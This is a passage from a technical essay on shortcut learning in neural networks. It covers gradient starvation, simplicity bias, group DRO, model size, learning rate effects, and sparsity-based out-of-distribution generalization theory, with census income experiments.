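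The same paper gives an example of such a correlation that nobody would notice by looking at the pictures. In a set of cat and dog photographs, most images had a bluish tint and the rest a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the drop to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

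A model with far more weights than training examples can also handle exceptions one at a time, by connecting the right answer to an accidental detail of a single image, such as its pixel noise. This changes its output on that image and almost nowhere else. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* calls this memorization and shows that, in a linear model, each memorized image adds to the squared norm of the weights. The rule that leaves the fewest images to memorize therefore tends to need the smallest weights. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, where the background matched in 95% and the shape was legible in 90%, a classifier that uses shape would have to memorize 100 images, and one that uses background only 50.

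### Why longer training helps so slowly

The margin argument describes where gradient descent would end up after unlimited time. In the first case, where every shape reading equals 1 and 95% of backgrounds match, the maximum-margin rule ignores the background, but gradient descent starts relying on it at the first step. All images have the same loss at that point, so they affect the weights equally. Each image pushes the shape weight up by 1, while 95% push the background weight up by 1 and 5% push it down by 1, for an average of 0.9. These pushes weaken as the loss falls, so correcting the reliance on the background takes far longer than learning it.

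With the exponential loss, e^(−score), and weights that start at zero, one can solve this case exactly. After training time t, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate,

background weight / shape weight = [ln(1 + 1.9t) − ln(1 + 0.1t)] / [ln(1 + 1.9t) + ln(1 + 0.1t)]

The ratio is 0.37 at t = 100, 0.18 at t = 10,000 and still 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. A classifier stopped at t = 10,000 will misclassify any new bird on a clashing background if the bird's shape reading is below 0.18. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t in all their easy tasks, provided that using the spurious feature would not increase the margin. They also prove that the ratio shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

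To see whether this happens in neural networks, they made two versions of each image in a set, one in which a spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it contradicted the label. They then copied the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies don't change which rule has the largest margin, so any difference must come from the path of training. Both a simple network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 relied more on the spurious feature after training on the set with copies.

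### Simple features first

So far the core feature has been as easy to compute as the spurious one, but it is usually harder, which makes the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero, and four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands along a line.

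Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. To see which features the networks used, they replaced one feature at a time with a value drawn at random from the data, so that it no longer carried information about the label. Randomizing the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while randomizing all the complex features at once made almost no difference. Similarly, networks trained on images of a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle.

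In another dataset, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature, so that no rule based on it could exceed 95% accuracy, while the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. This shortcut lowers accuracy even on data like the training data, so the trade-off in the noisy bird example, where the background was the more accurate cue, can't explain it. Training several networks and combining them did not help, and neither did adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images chosen to cause errors.

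These datasets contain an unusually sharp contrast between simple and complex features, and networks trained on Waterbirds still make some use of the birds. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier work had to use partly artificial data because features had no general definition. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have a simplicity bias.

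Learning the simple feature first is harmful mainly because the network often doesn't learn the complex one afterwards. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the cause. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 at the start. Once the background alone gives an image a score of 5 for the right label, it falls to 0.0067, and the image has about 75 times less effect on the weights, including those that would have come to detect the bird's shape.

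*Gradient Starvation* (2020) makes this precise. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the network's response to j at the end of training:

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

where s_i is the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* is the final response to feature j. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof covers two features, two classes and very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

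A small change in the data can make a network ignore a useful feature. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two sets of points in the plane with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary. The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, restored it by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squares of the network's outputs. This penalty keeps the outputs from growing very large, so examples that the network already classifies correctly continue to influence its weights.

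Gradient starvation is a drawback only if the dominant feature no longer predicts the label at test time. Otherwise, according to the paper, ignoring weaker features protects against overfitting.

### A proof for the XOR problem

The theory of gradient starvation assumes that a network's features stay almost fixed during training, but real networks learn their features as they train. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network without that assumption. Each input is a list of d values, each of which is 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither value predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. All the other values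 are random.

The network has two layers and trains by SGD on fresh examples at every step. The theorem requires small initial weights, a large batch size and a λ that shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. Then, with high probability, after a number of steps on the order of log(d) divided by the learning rate (slightly fewer for one range of initial weights),

accuracy on the majority ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

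accuracy on the minority ≤ d^(−C)

where C is a positive constant. For long inputs the network is almost always right when the shortcut holds and almost always wrong when it fails. Earlier work had shown that about this much training is enough to learn XOR when the third value is random, so the shortcut prevents the network from learning something it could otherwise have learned.

In the proof, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut gets a head start of roughly √d because a single value pushes the weights consistently from the first step, while a combination of two does not. Soon the network's answers depend only on the shortcut. The majority examples then have high scores and small gradients, which slows the growth of the shortcut weights but slows the growth of the XOR weights far more.

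Since the theorem needs exceptions to become vanishingly rare, it does not settle what happens at a fixed rate such as 10%. LaBonte and Muthukumar approach that case with simulations and a simplified model of one neuron. In the model, the shortcut weight stops growing once the network's confidence in the shortcut matches how often the shortcut is right. The exceptions keep producing loss after that, and XOR grows at the rate

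2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. When exceptions are rare, the network may learn the core feature too late for it to matter. In simulations with enough exceptions, XOR overtook the shortcut, but the network kept both, in separate sets of neurons. This matters for methods that retrain only the last layer, because they need the network to have learned the core feature already.

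### Putting the worst group first

If the average loss rewards the shortcut, one response is to minimize something else. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) looks for the weights θ that solve

minimize over θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss on the training images in g)

A classifier that relies on the background then gains nothing from doing well on the majority, because its loss on landbirds over water determines the result. The method requires a group label for every training image, but not for test images.

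Sagawa and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
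|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard settings | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard settings | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

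With standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training image, memorizing those from minority groups. The loss was therefore close to zero in every group, which left little difference between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the worst group's loss. On the third dataset, Waterbirds, group DRO gained 17 points without extra regularization, which the paper's summary does not mention.

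Regularization here means anything that keeps a network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues used weight decay 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than the default, or stopped training after a few passes through the data. Either way, the network could no longer memorize every exception, so group DRO had to find a rule that worked for all groups. Strong weight decay did not help BERT, which improved only with early stopping. Group DRO with early stopping had lower average accuracy than ordinary training, at 93.2% versus 97.3% on Waterbirds and 91.8% versus 94.8% on CelebA.

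In the ERM column, regularization lowers worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, as the margin argument would suggest. Weight decay favours small weights, and the rule with the smallest weights was the one that used the background. A network that can't fit every image must get some wrong, and errors on the minority images add the least to the average loss. With strong weight decay, ERM got only 35.7% of the worst Waterbirds group right even on the training set, where group DRO got 97.5%.

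Models also generalize worse on small groups. With strong weight decay and group DRO, accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a tuned constant, so that training gives more weight to the groups where accuracy is most likely to drop on new data.

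### When a larger model does worse

Reducing the number of weights can be an alternative to stronger regularization. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* varied model size while weighting the training images so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had 74.4% accuracy on the worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had less than 40%. On Waterbirds, the model was a linear classifier on random combinations of image features. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations, and at most 57.6% with enough combinations to fit all the training data. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

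The bird example shows why both model size and weighting matter. The table covers only the two pure rules and assumes that a large model learns the one that leaves fewer images to memorize.

| Learner | Rule "go by background" | Rule "go by shape" | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, every image counts equally | wrong on 5% | wrong on 10% | background |
| Small model, every group counts equally | wrong on 50% | wrong on 10% | shape |
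| Large model, either weighting | memorizes 50 of 1,000 | memorizes 100 of 1,000 | background |
| Large model, groups cut to the same size | memorizes 50 of 100 | memorizes 10 of 100 | shape |

Weighting changes how much each error counts, so it makes no difference to a model that makes no errors on the training set. Discarding majority images does have an effect, because it removes images that made the background rule an easy way to fit the training data.

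The study's simulations confirm that larger models do worse on the worst group only when the majority is large and the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. If the groups are equal in size, or the core feature is clear enough, larger models do better on the worst group as well. The accompanying theorem covers an extreme case, in which at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the spurious feature is almost noise-free. In that case, a sufficiently large linear model gets at most a third of the worst group right, while a model that cannot memorize can get over three quarters right if it weights the groups equally.

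On real data, discarding images worked surprisingly well. A large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA, with every group cut to the size of the smallest, reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group. The best small network trained on the full dataset scored ten points lower on the worst group, with about the same average accuracy. Without reweighting or discarding images to balance the groups, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, so using a smaller model is not enough by itself.

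### When imbalance helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, describe a case in which balanced training groups were the worst choice, whereas the results above suggest making groups as balanced as possible. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to classify the sum as odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label in training and ran each setting 30 times. A run succeeded if the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 examples in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong. The attention heads in the table below are the parts of a transformer that select which items in the list to read.

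| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | In 70% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

As the earlier results would predict, the one-layer, one-head network got stuck on the shortcut as the shortcut became more reliable. The two-layer networks also learned the shortcut first, and their accuracy on the exceptions fell almost to zero. But in many runs, after anything from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on the exceptions rose to 100% while accuracy on the other examples stayed high.

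Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. Once the shortcut classifies 90% of the examples with near-zero loss, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the exceptions dominate it. The same thing happens to the majority examples in gradient starvation, but here there are enough exceptions, and the network is large enough, for it to learn the correct rule from the remaining gradient. A second layer may let the network do this without first unlearning the shortcut.

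The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. In the successful type of network, the gradient from the exceptions was on average about 17 times as strong as that from the other examples, but it was also 9 times as strong in the one-layer network that never escaped. The ratio would also be 9 if training had stalled because the two groups' gradients cancelled, since each exception in the 10% would then have to contribute nine times as much as each example in the 90%.

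The failure at 50% may also have a simpler cause. A shortcut that is right half the time carries no information, so a network that fails there has failed to learn to add, rather than been misled by the shortcut. The largest number is one of the five terms in the sum, and learning whether it is odd may be a useful first step towards learning the rest. This benefit might not carry over to photographs of birds, because the background is not part of the bird. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, an easier task, the network with two layers and two heads succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data.

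In a variant with three labels, where the shortcut is right a third of the time by chance, training succeeded more often when the shortcut was right either more or less often than that. With the first number in the list as the shortcut, the larger network succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, in none at 33%, and in 90% at 50%. But a second layer didn't always help. With the largest number as the shortcut, a one-layer network had the highest success rate, at 50%, and no two-layer network exceeded 27%.

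Stronger weight decay made the successes less stable. With four times as much weight decay, 21 of 30 runs of the larger network still reached the correct rule at 90% imbalance, but 15 of those 21 later lost it. Chou and Hoang's result shows that equal groups are not the best training set for every task. They did not test group DRO, reweighting or the removal of majority examples, so their result doesn't show that these methods fail.

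### Learning rate and batch size

Regularization can come from the learning rate as well as from an explicit penalty. Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate on CelebA, Waterbirds and datasets with planted correlations, including coloured digits and images that join a digit to a photograph. In the planted datasets, between 2.5% and 10% of the training images contradicted the shortcut. Large learning rates consistently made networks more robust, and the networks' internal features followed the core feature more closely. The networks also kept more of their accuracy when many neurons were removed. Other settings and regularizers could match some of these benefits, but large learning rates compared favourably at providing them together.

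In Barsbey and colleagues' explanation, a large learning rate leads the network to make confident mistakes on images that contradict the shortcut. These mistakes produce a high loss and a strong gradient, so a few such images can outweigh many that the network already gets right. This resembles shortcut saturation, except that the exceptions gain influence from the learning rate rather than from their share of the data. Barsbey and colleagues also argue that large learning rates do well on ordinary benchmarks partly because those benchmarks contain rare, unnoticed spurious correlations.

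Smaller batches seem to have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that digit classifiers relied less on colour when trained with smaller batches, and more when random noise was added to the images. Their theory predicts that gradient descent on the whole training set favours the shortcut, while SGD on small batches favours the core feature. They assume that the network already contains a subnetwork for each feature, which is a strong assumption because forming the core subnetwork is the hard part of the XOR problem. The XOR theorem, in which SGD learns the shortcut, does not contradict their work, because it requires batches so large that their gradients barely differ from those of the full data.

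### When to expect a smaller or more regularized model to help

Regularization matters most clearly when a model fits the training set perfectly, even though its objective gives every group equal weight or focuses on the worst one. If accuracy on the worst training group is close to 100% but the same group does badly on test data, the network has probably memorized the exceptions. Its training loss is then near zero on every group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Stronger weight decay, earlier stopping or a smaller network can force it to learn a rule that covers the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group test accuracy on CelebA by about 45 points this way. If accuracy on the worst training group is already low, more regularization will probably lower it further, and changing the objective should come first.

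The network must also be large enough to learn the core feature. The one-layer transformers had little capacity for anything beyond the shortcut, and shrinking them further would hardly have helped. The capacity needed depends on how complex the core feature is, which is hard to know in advance, so in practice one has to try several sizes and compare them on validation images with group labels.

When the groups are equal in size, there is little reason to prefer a small model, and on CelebA and Waterbirds larger networks then did better on every measure. If the training set has no exceptions to the correlation, a limit on the size of the weights restricts the use of both shape and background. The network will then favour whichever feature it can use with smaller weights, which is likely to be the background if it has to recognize a bird from any angle.

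## Predictors restricted to a few features

Weight decay makes weights small but rarely makes them exactly zero, so a network trained with it can still use every feature it receives. A stricter option is to limit how many features a predictor may use. Aaronson and colleagues work out when this limit helps with out-of-distribution generalization.

### Why a sparse rule can transfer

Suppose each input is a list of n features. A hypothesis is k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of them. For example, a rule that predicts income from only age, education and working hours is 3-sparse, even if the table has 1,000 features. The learner doesn't know in advance which features matter, so its hypothesis space contains the rules for every choice of k features.

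The VC dimension measures how rich a hypothesis space is. It is the largest number of points that the rules in the space can label in every possible way. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line can label three points in all eight ways, provided the points aren't all on one line, but they can't label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear rules on n features have a VC dimension of n + 1. The richer the space, the more likely it is that some bad rule fits the training data by chance.

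If the rules on a fixed set of k features have a VC dimension of at most d, Aaronson and colleagues show that

VC dimension of the k-sparse rules ≤ 4d + 10k ln n

The second term comes from having to search for the right features. For linear rules on 3 of 1,000 features, d is 4 and the bound is 4·4 + 10·3·ln 1000, or about 223, compared with 1,001 for unrestricted linear rules. With a million features, the bound rises only to about 430, while the unrestricted figure rises to 1,000,001.

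The true reduction is larger. Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, prove that linear rules that use at most k of n features and have no constant term have a VC dimension between k log₂(2n/k) and 2k log₂(en/k). For 3 of 1,000 features, these limits are about 28 and 59. Treating a constant term as a fourth feature raises the upper limit to about 75, so the figure of 223 is at least about three times too high.

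Now suppose that some k-sparse rule gives the correct label for every input. Aaronson and colleagues prove that a number of training examples of order

(d + k log n) / ε

is enough, up to a further logarithmic factor. With high probability, every k-sparse rule that fits all of these examples then has an error rate of at most ε, both on the training distribution and on many others. The proof has four steps:

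1. Let f be the true rule and h the learned one, and let A be the set of features that at least one of them uses. A contains at most 2k features.
2. By a classical theorem that Blumer and colleagues published in 1989, this many examples ensure that h and f disagree on at most a fraction ε of the training distribution.
3. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A.
4. If those features have the same joint distribution at test time, then h and f disagree exactly as often as in training. The error rate is therefore still at most ε, however much the other features have changed.

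Steps 3 and 4 would work for any rule. The limit on k matters because it keeps A small. When a linear rule may use only 3 of 1,000 features, the distribution of at most six features has to stay the same, while an unrestricted rule might depend on all 1,000.

The set A must include the features used by both the learned rule and the true rule. In the red pixel example, a limit of two features allows both the plain cat detector and the classifier that flips its answer when the pixel is yellow. The theorem then covers the flipping classifier only on test data where the pixel is still red. A designer can check which features the learned rule uses but usually doesn't know which ones the true rule uses, and so can't confirm from the training data alone that a particular test set meets the condition.

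### When training and test data only partly overlap

The condition in step 4 is too strict for many shifts, including a change in how often birds appear over water. Aaronson and colleagues relax it with the weight ratio, a quantity from earlier work on domain adaptation. An event here means any set of combinations of feature values, and the weight ratio r is

r = the lowest value of P_train(event) / P_test(event)

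over all events that involve only the features in A and have a probability of at least ε at test time. If r is 0.1, nothing that matters at test time was more than ten times rarer in training. The number of examples needed then grows by a factor of 1/r, plus a logarithmic term.

The bird photographs from the first section, which are not in the paper, can illustrate this. Suppose the learner can use only one feature, it always reads shape correctly, and backgrounds are random at test time. If the learned rule uses background, A contains both shape and background, and r is 0.1 (5% divided by 50%), which explains the tenfold increase in data mentioned earlier. If the learned rule uses shape, A contains only shape, whose distribution hasn't changed, so r is 1.

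The extra data is used to rule out the background rule. A single photograph of a bird on the wrong background is enough to do this, and a random sample of 59 training photographs has a 95% chance of containing one. The theorem requires more than 59 photographs because it covers every rule in the hypothesis space at once. If the training set could never contain a bird on the wrong background, r would be zero and there would be no guarantee for the background rule.

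When the shape reading is right only 90% of the time, no rule in the space is perfect and this version of the theorem doesn't apply. Aaronson and colleagues also prove an "agnostic" version, for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors:

test error ≤ (opt + λ) / r + ε

Here opt is the lowest training error that any rule in the space can achieve, and λ is the lowest sum of training error and test error. The set A now combines the features of the learned rule with those of the rule that achieves λ. The number of examples needed grows with 1/(r²ε²).

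| Rule | Training error | Test error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| go by background | 5% | 50% | 55% |
| go by shape | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Here opt is 0.05, from the background rule, and λ is 0.20, from the shape rule. The two cues disagree in 14% of the training images and 50% of the test images, so r is 0.28. The bound on the test error is 0.25/0.28 + ε, or about 0.89 + ε. This is useless, since guessing would give an error of 0.5. A sharper proof would hardly help, because the learner chooses the background rule, which is wrong on half the test images, so no correct bound could be below 0.5.

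If the shape reading is instead right 98% of the time, the shape rule has the lowest training error as well as the lowest sum, so A contains only the shape and r is 1. The bound is 6% (0.02 + 0.04) plus ε, and the true test error is 2%. In this example, the theorem is informative only when the core feature is the better predictor in training.

### Why counting features can't separate shape from background

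Limiting the number of features a predictor can use cannot make it favour shape over background, because each is a single feature. Such a limit excludes only unnecessary additions to a rule that already works, such as a dependence on the top-left pixel.

When the features are raw pixels, limiting their number may favour the wrong rule. One blue pixel in a corner is some evidence of water, while recognizing a bird by its shape takes many pixels, so the limit would push a learner towards the background. Sparsity works only if the features already correspond to meaningful properties, which Aaronson and colleagues state as a premise of their theory. Their answer to Goodman's riddle also depends on this premise, since "green" is simpler than "grue" only if colour and time are the basic features.

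*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) gives some experimental evidence that the number of features is not what matters most. LassoNet is a neural network that selects input features while it trains, mainly by how much they reduce the training loss. On coloured digits, it may therefore keep features that carry the colour shortcut. The paper's variant also trains on inputs with small worst-case changes, which favours features whose contribution is stable under those changes. It had higher OOD accuracy than plain LassoNet at almost the same sparsity (0.969 and 0.966), so the improvement must come from which features it selected or how it used them.

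### Subspace juntas

The count of features also depends on how someone chose to write down the data. If a table lists the sum and the difference of two measurements instead of the measurements themselves, a rule that used one column now needs two, although the rule is the same. The first layer of a neural network mixes its inputs in a similar way. To remove this dependence, Aaronson and colleagues define a k-subspace junta as a rule of the form

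f(x) = g(Wx)

where W turns the n features into k weighted sums and g is a rule that uses only those sums. ("Junta" is a term in computer science for a function that depends on few variables.) A sparse rule is the special case in which each sum consists of a single feature. The average brightness of an image depends on every pixel, but it is only one weighted sum, so a rule based on it is a 1-subspace junta.

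The same proof works with weighted sums in place of features. If the sums that the true and learned rules use have the same joint distribution in training and at test, the error rate is the same in both, however the data changes in other directions. There is also a version for partial overlap.

However, the reduction in training examples mostly disappears. Every linear rule on 1,000 features is a 1-subspace junta, because it compares one weighted sum with a threshold. The VC dimension is therefore at least 1,001 again, and only the condition for transfer is weaker than for an arbitrary rule.

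For some choices of g, the VC dimension is infinite. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs 1 if the whole-number part of a weighted sum is odd and 0 if it is even. If points lie at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along a line, then for any list of labels there is a direction for the weights whose cosine with that line has those labels as its binary digits. Each doubling of the distance moves the next digit to just left of the binary point, where it determines whether the whole-number part is odd. The rule can therefore fit any labels on any number of these points, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

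To avoid this, they restrict g to combinations of t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ. This still covers neural networks whose units are piecewise polynomial, including the common ReLU units. The VC dimension is then at most

2(kn + tc) log(12t(ℓ+1))

where c is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree ℓ with k variables. The bound grows in proportion to n, which is unavoidable because linear rules are included. Aaronson and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on k can be improved.

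Restricting predictors to subspace juntas doesn't stop them from relying on the background either. If a network represents "water behind the bird" as one weighted sum of its inputs, a rule that uses that sum is as simple as a rule that uses a weighted sum for the bird's shape.

### Finding the features

The theorems cover every sparse rule that fits the data but give no method for finding one, and Aaronson and colleagues list an algorithm for recovering the relevant subspace as an open problem. For sparse rules, one could in principle try every set of features. With 1,000 features, a computer could work through the roughly 166 million sets of 3, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of 10, which is too many to try.

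Abramovich and Grinshtein analyse a method that adds a penalty for each feature used. They show that its worst-case error on data like the training data is of the best possible order, but the same obstacle arises, because running the method exactly requires a search over all sets of features. The usual substitute is the lasso, or L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. The lasso sets many weights to exactly zero because its pull on a weight stays constant as the weight shrinks, whereas the pull of weight decay weakens. Its guarantees are weaker and need extra conditions on the data. Abramovich and Grinshtein also adapt a related penalty, Slope, from linear to logistic regression and show that it reaches the optimal order under a condition of its own.

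Another approach is to look for the target's Markov boundary, the set of features that makes all the others redundant. In a causal diagram, this set consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, tested how much knowing this set helps. They generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, and compared models trained on all features with models trained on the true boundary.

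The boundary reduced the median prediction error by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method with weight decay, and by 24% for a small neural network. It reduced the error by 18% and 12% for TabICL and TabPFN, two large pretrained models for tables. The error fell by only 4% for boosted decision trees and 2% for the lasso, both of which already select features.

A formula for ordinary linear regression shows where the gain comes from. With n examples and p features that include the whole boundary, the expected squared error exceeds the best possible value by

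σ²p / (n − p − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples, the excess is 0.3% of the noise variance for 3 features and about 100% for 500 features.

In practice, users have to estimate the boundary, and Wan and colleagues found that using an estimate rarely beat using all the features. One of the three estimation methods finished only 9.4% of the tasks with 80 features within the computing limit, and none with 100. The other two reached 200 features, but the boundary helps most at larger sizes. The estimates also tended to leave out features that belonged in the boundary. This is worse than including unnecessary ones, because only the harm from an unnecessary feature shrinks as the sample grows.

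These experiments don't test for shortcuts, because the training and test data in each task follow the same causal diagram. The Markov boundary can also contain spurious features. When bird shapes are blurred, the background gives information about the label that the blurred shapes lack, so the background is part of the boundary.

### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate their theory with census data from 2024. The task is to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They use 81,451 people from California for training and validation, and 58,797 from Texas for the out-of-distribution test. They kept only people in the 30 most common occupations. The data has 29 features, including age, education and place of birth. Each categorical feature becomes one column per category, which makes 711 columns in all. Only 287 of these come from the features usually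 used for this task.

Aaronson and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, with an L1 penalty. They tried 17 penalty strengths on five random splits of the California data, and the table shows eight of those strengths. The penalty column gives the penalty's weight relative to the loss. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on people with incomes above and below $50,000.

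| Penalty | Columns used | Balanced accuracy, California validation | Balanced accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 644 | 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 188 | 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 35 | 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 10 | 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 0.2 | 701 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| 0.01 | 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 102 columns and then falls by 9.5 points, while validation accuracy in California barely changes. At around 100 columns, the model starts to use some columns whose distributions differ more between the two states. This fits the theory that a rule using more features needs more of them to stay the same.

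Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association between sparsity and OOD performance, and their caution is justified. The theorem requires the joint distribution of the features in A to match, but they compared the columns one at a time and don't know which features the true rule uses. The data also covers only one pair of states.

The table also suggests a problem with the penalty, which changes the size of the weights as well as the number of columns. In Texas, adding 347 columns (from 102 to 449) lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, while adding only 30 (from 672 to 702) lowers it by 5.6 points as the penalty becomes 200 times weaker. In the last step, the number of columns barely changes, yet accuracy falls by another 1.7 points. Most of the decline therefore probably comes from larger weights rather than from additional features.

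The encoding may also contribute. Aaronson and colleagues dropped categories that occur only in Texas, so a Texan in such a category has zeros in every column for that feature, while every Californian has a 1 in one of those columns. A model with a weak penalty can therefore add the same amount to the weights of all those columns and subtract it elsewhere without changing its predictions for Californians. For that Texan, the two changes don't cancel.

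Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy would have selected the model with 449 columns, which scored 0.6 points below the peak in Texas. Statisticians often prefer the simplest model whose score is about as good as the best. If that means within one standard deviation across the five splits, the model with 102 columns just qualifies. A preference for sparsity would therefore have helped slightly on this dataset, and the large losses came from settings with almost no penalty.

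### When dropping features pays

A broader test gives less support for restricting the features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 prediction tasks on tables of data about health, employment, education and politics, including an earlier version of the census-income task. Each task had a natural shift, for example between regions or groups of people. For each task, they identified the features that clearly influence the target and a larger set of features that arguably do, then trained a range of models on each set and on all the features.

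Models with all features had the highest accuracy on both the training domain and the new one in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. In 7 tasks, models restricted to the clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none of them significantly outperformed the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every subset that did better there lacked the feature recording which skill the question tests. That feature almost certainly influences the answer, so a rule of keeping only causes would have kept it.

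This conflicts less with the census experiment than it seems to. Nastl and Hardt tuned their models on validation data, and in the census experiment tuning by validation accuracy already avoids most of the loss in Texas. They also chose subsets by causal knowledge or at random, whereas the lasso chooses columns for their predictive value.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets where predictors using only the causal features did worst compared with those using the full set. Many of the non-causal features had almost the same relation to the target in both domains, so removing them only threw away information. Some features labelled as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, had shifted a great deal. This suggests either that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured factors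 influenced both the feature and the target.

They demonstrate the point with artificial data from the formula

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. If s is still 1 at test time, a linear model with all the features does better. If s is −1, so that the relation has reversed, the model that uses only x does better.

Suppose r is independent of x and there is plenty of training data, and let V be the variance of b·r. The model with all features is still fitted to s = 1, which adds (1 − s)²V to its squared error. The model with x alone omits r, which adds s²V. The two errors are equal at s = 1/2, so dropping the features helps only if their relation to the target loses more than half its strength, disappears or reverses. It disappears, for example, when bird photographs are given random backgrounds. Ordinary differences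 between regions or groups are often milder, which would explain why Nastl and Hardt found so little benefit.

### Sparsity inside large models

Sparsity can also be a property of the task instead of a limit on the learner. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs* (2025) studies why some language models trained on short texts work on longer ones. It proves that an idealized transformer can handle longer texts if each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on only a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. As in the theory of Aaronson and colleagues, the irrelevant part of the input can change freely, and here it can also grow.

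A more direct way to get sparse predictors from a large model is to start from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal activity into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. People can often interpret these features, so the features might supply the meaningful units that raw pixels lack.

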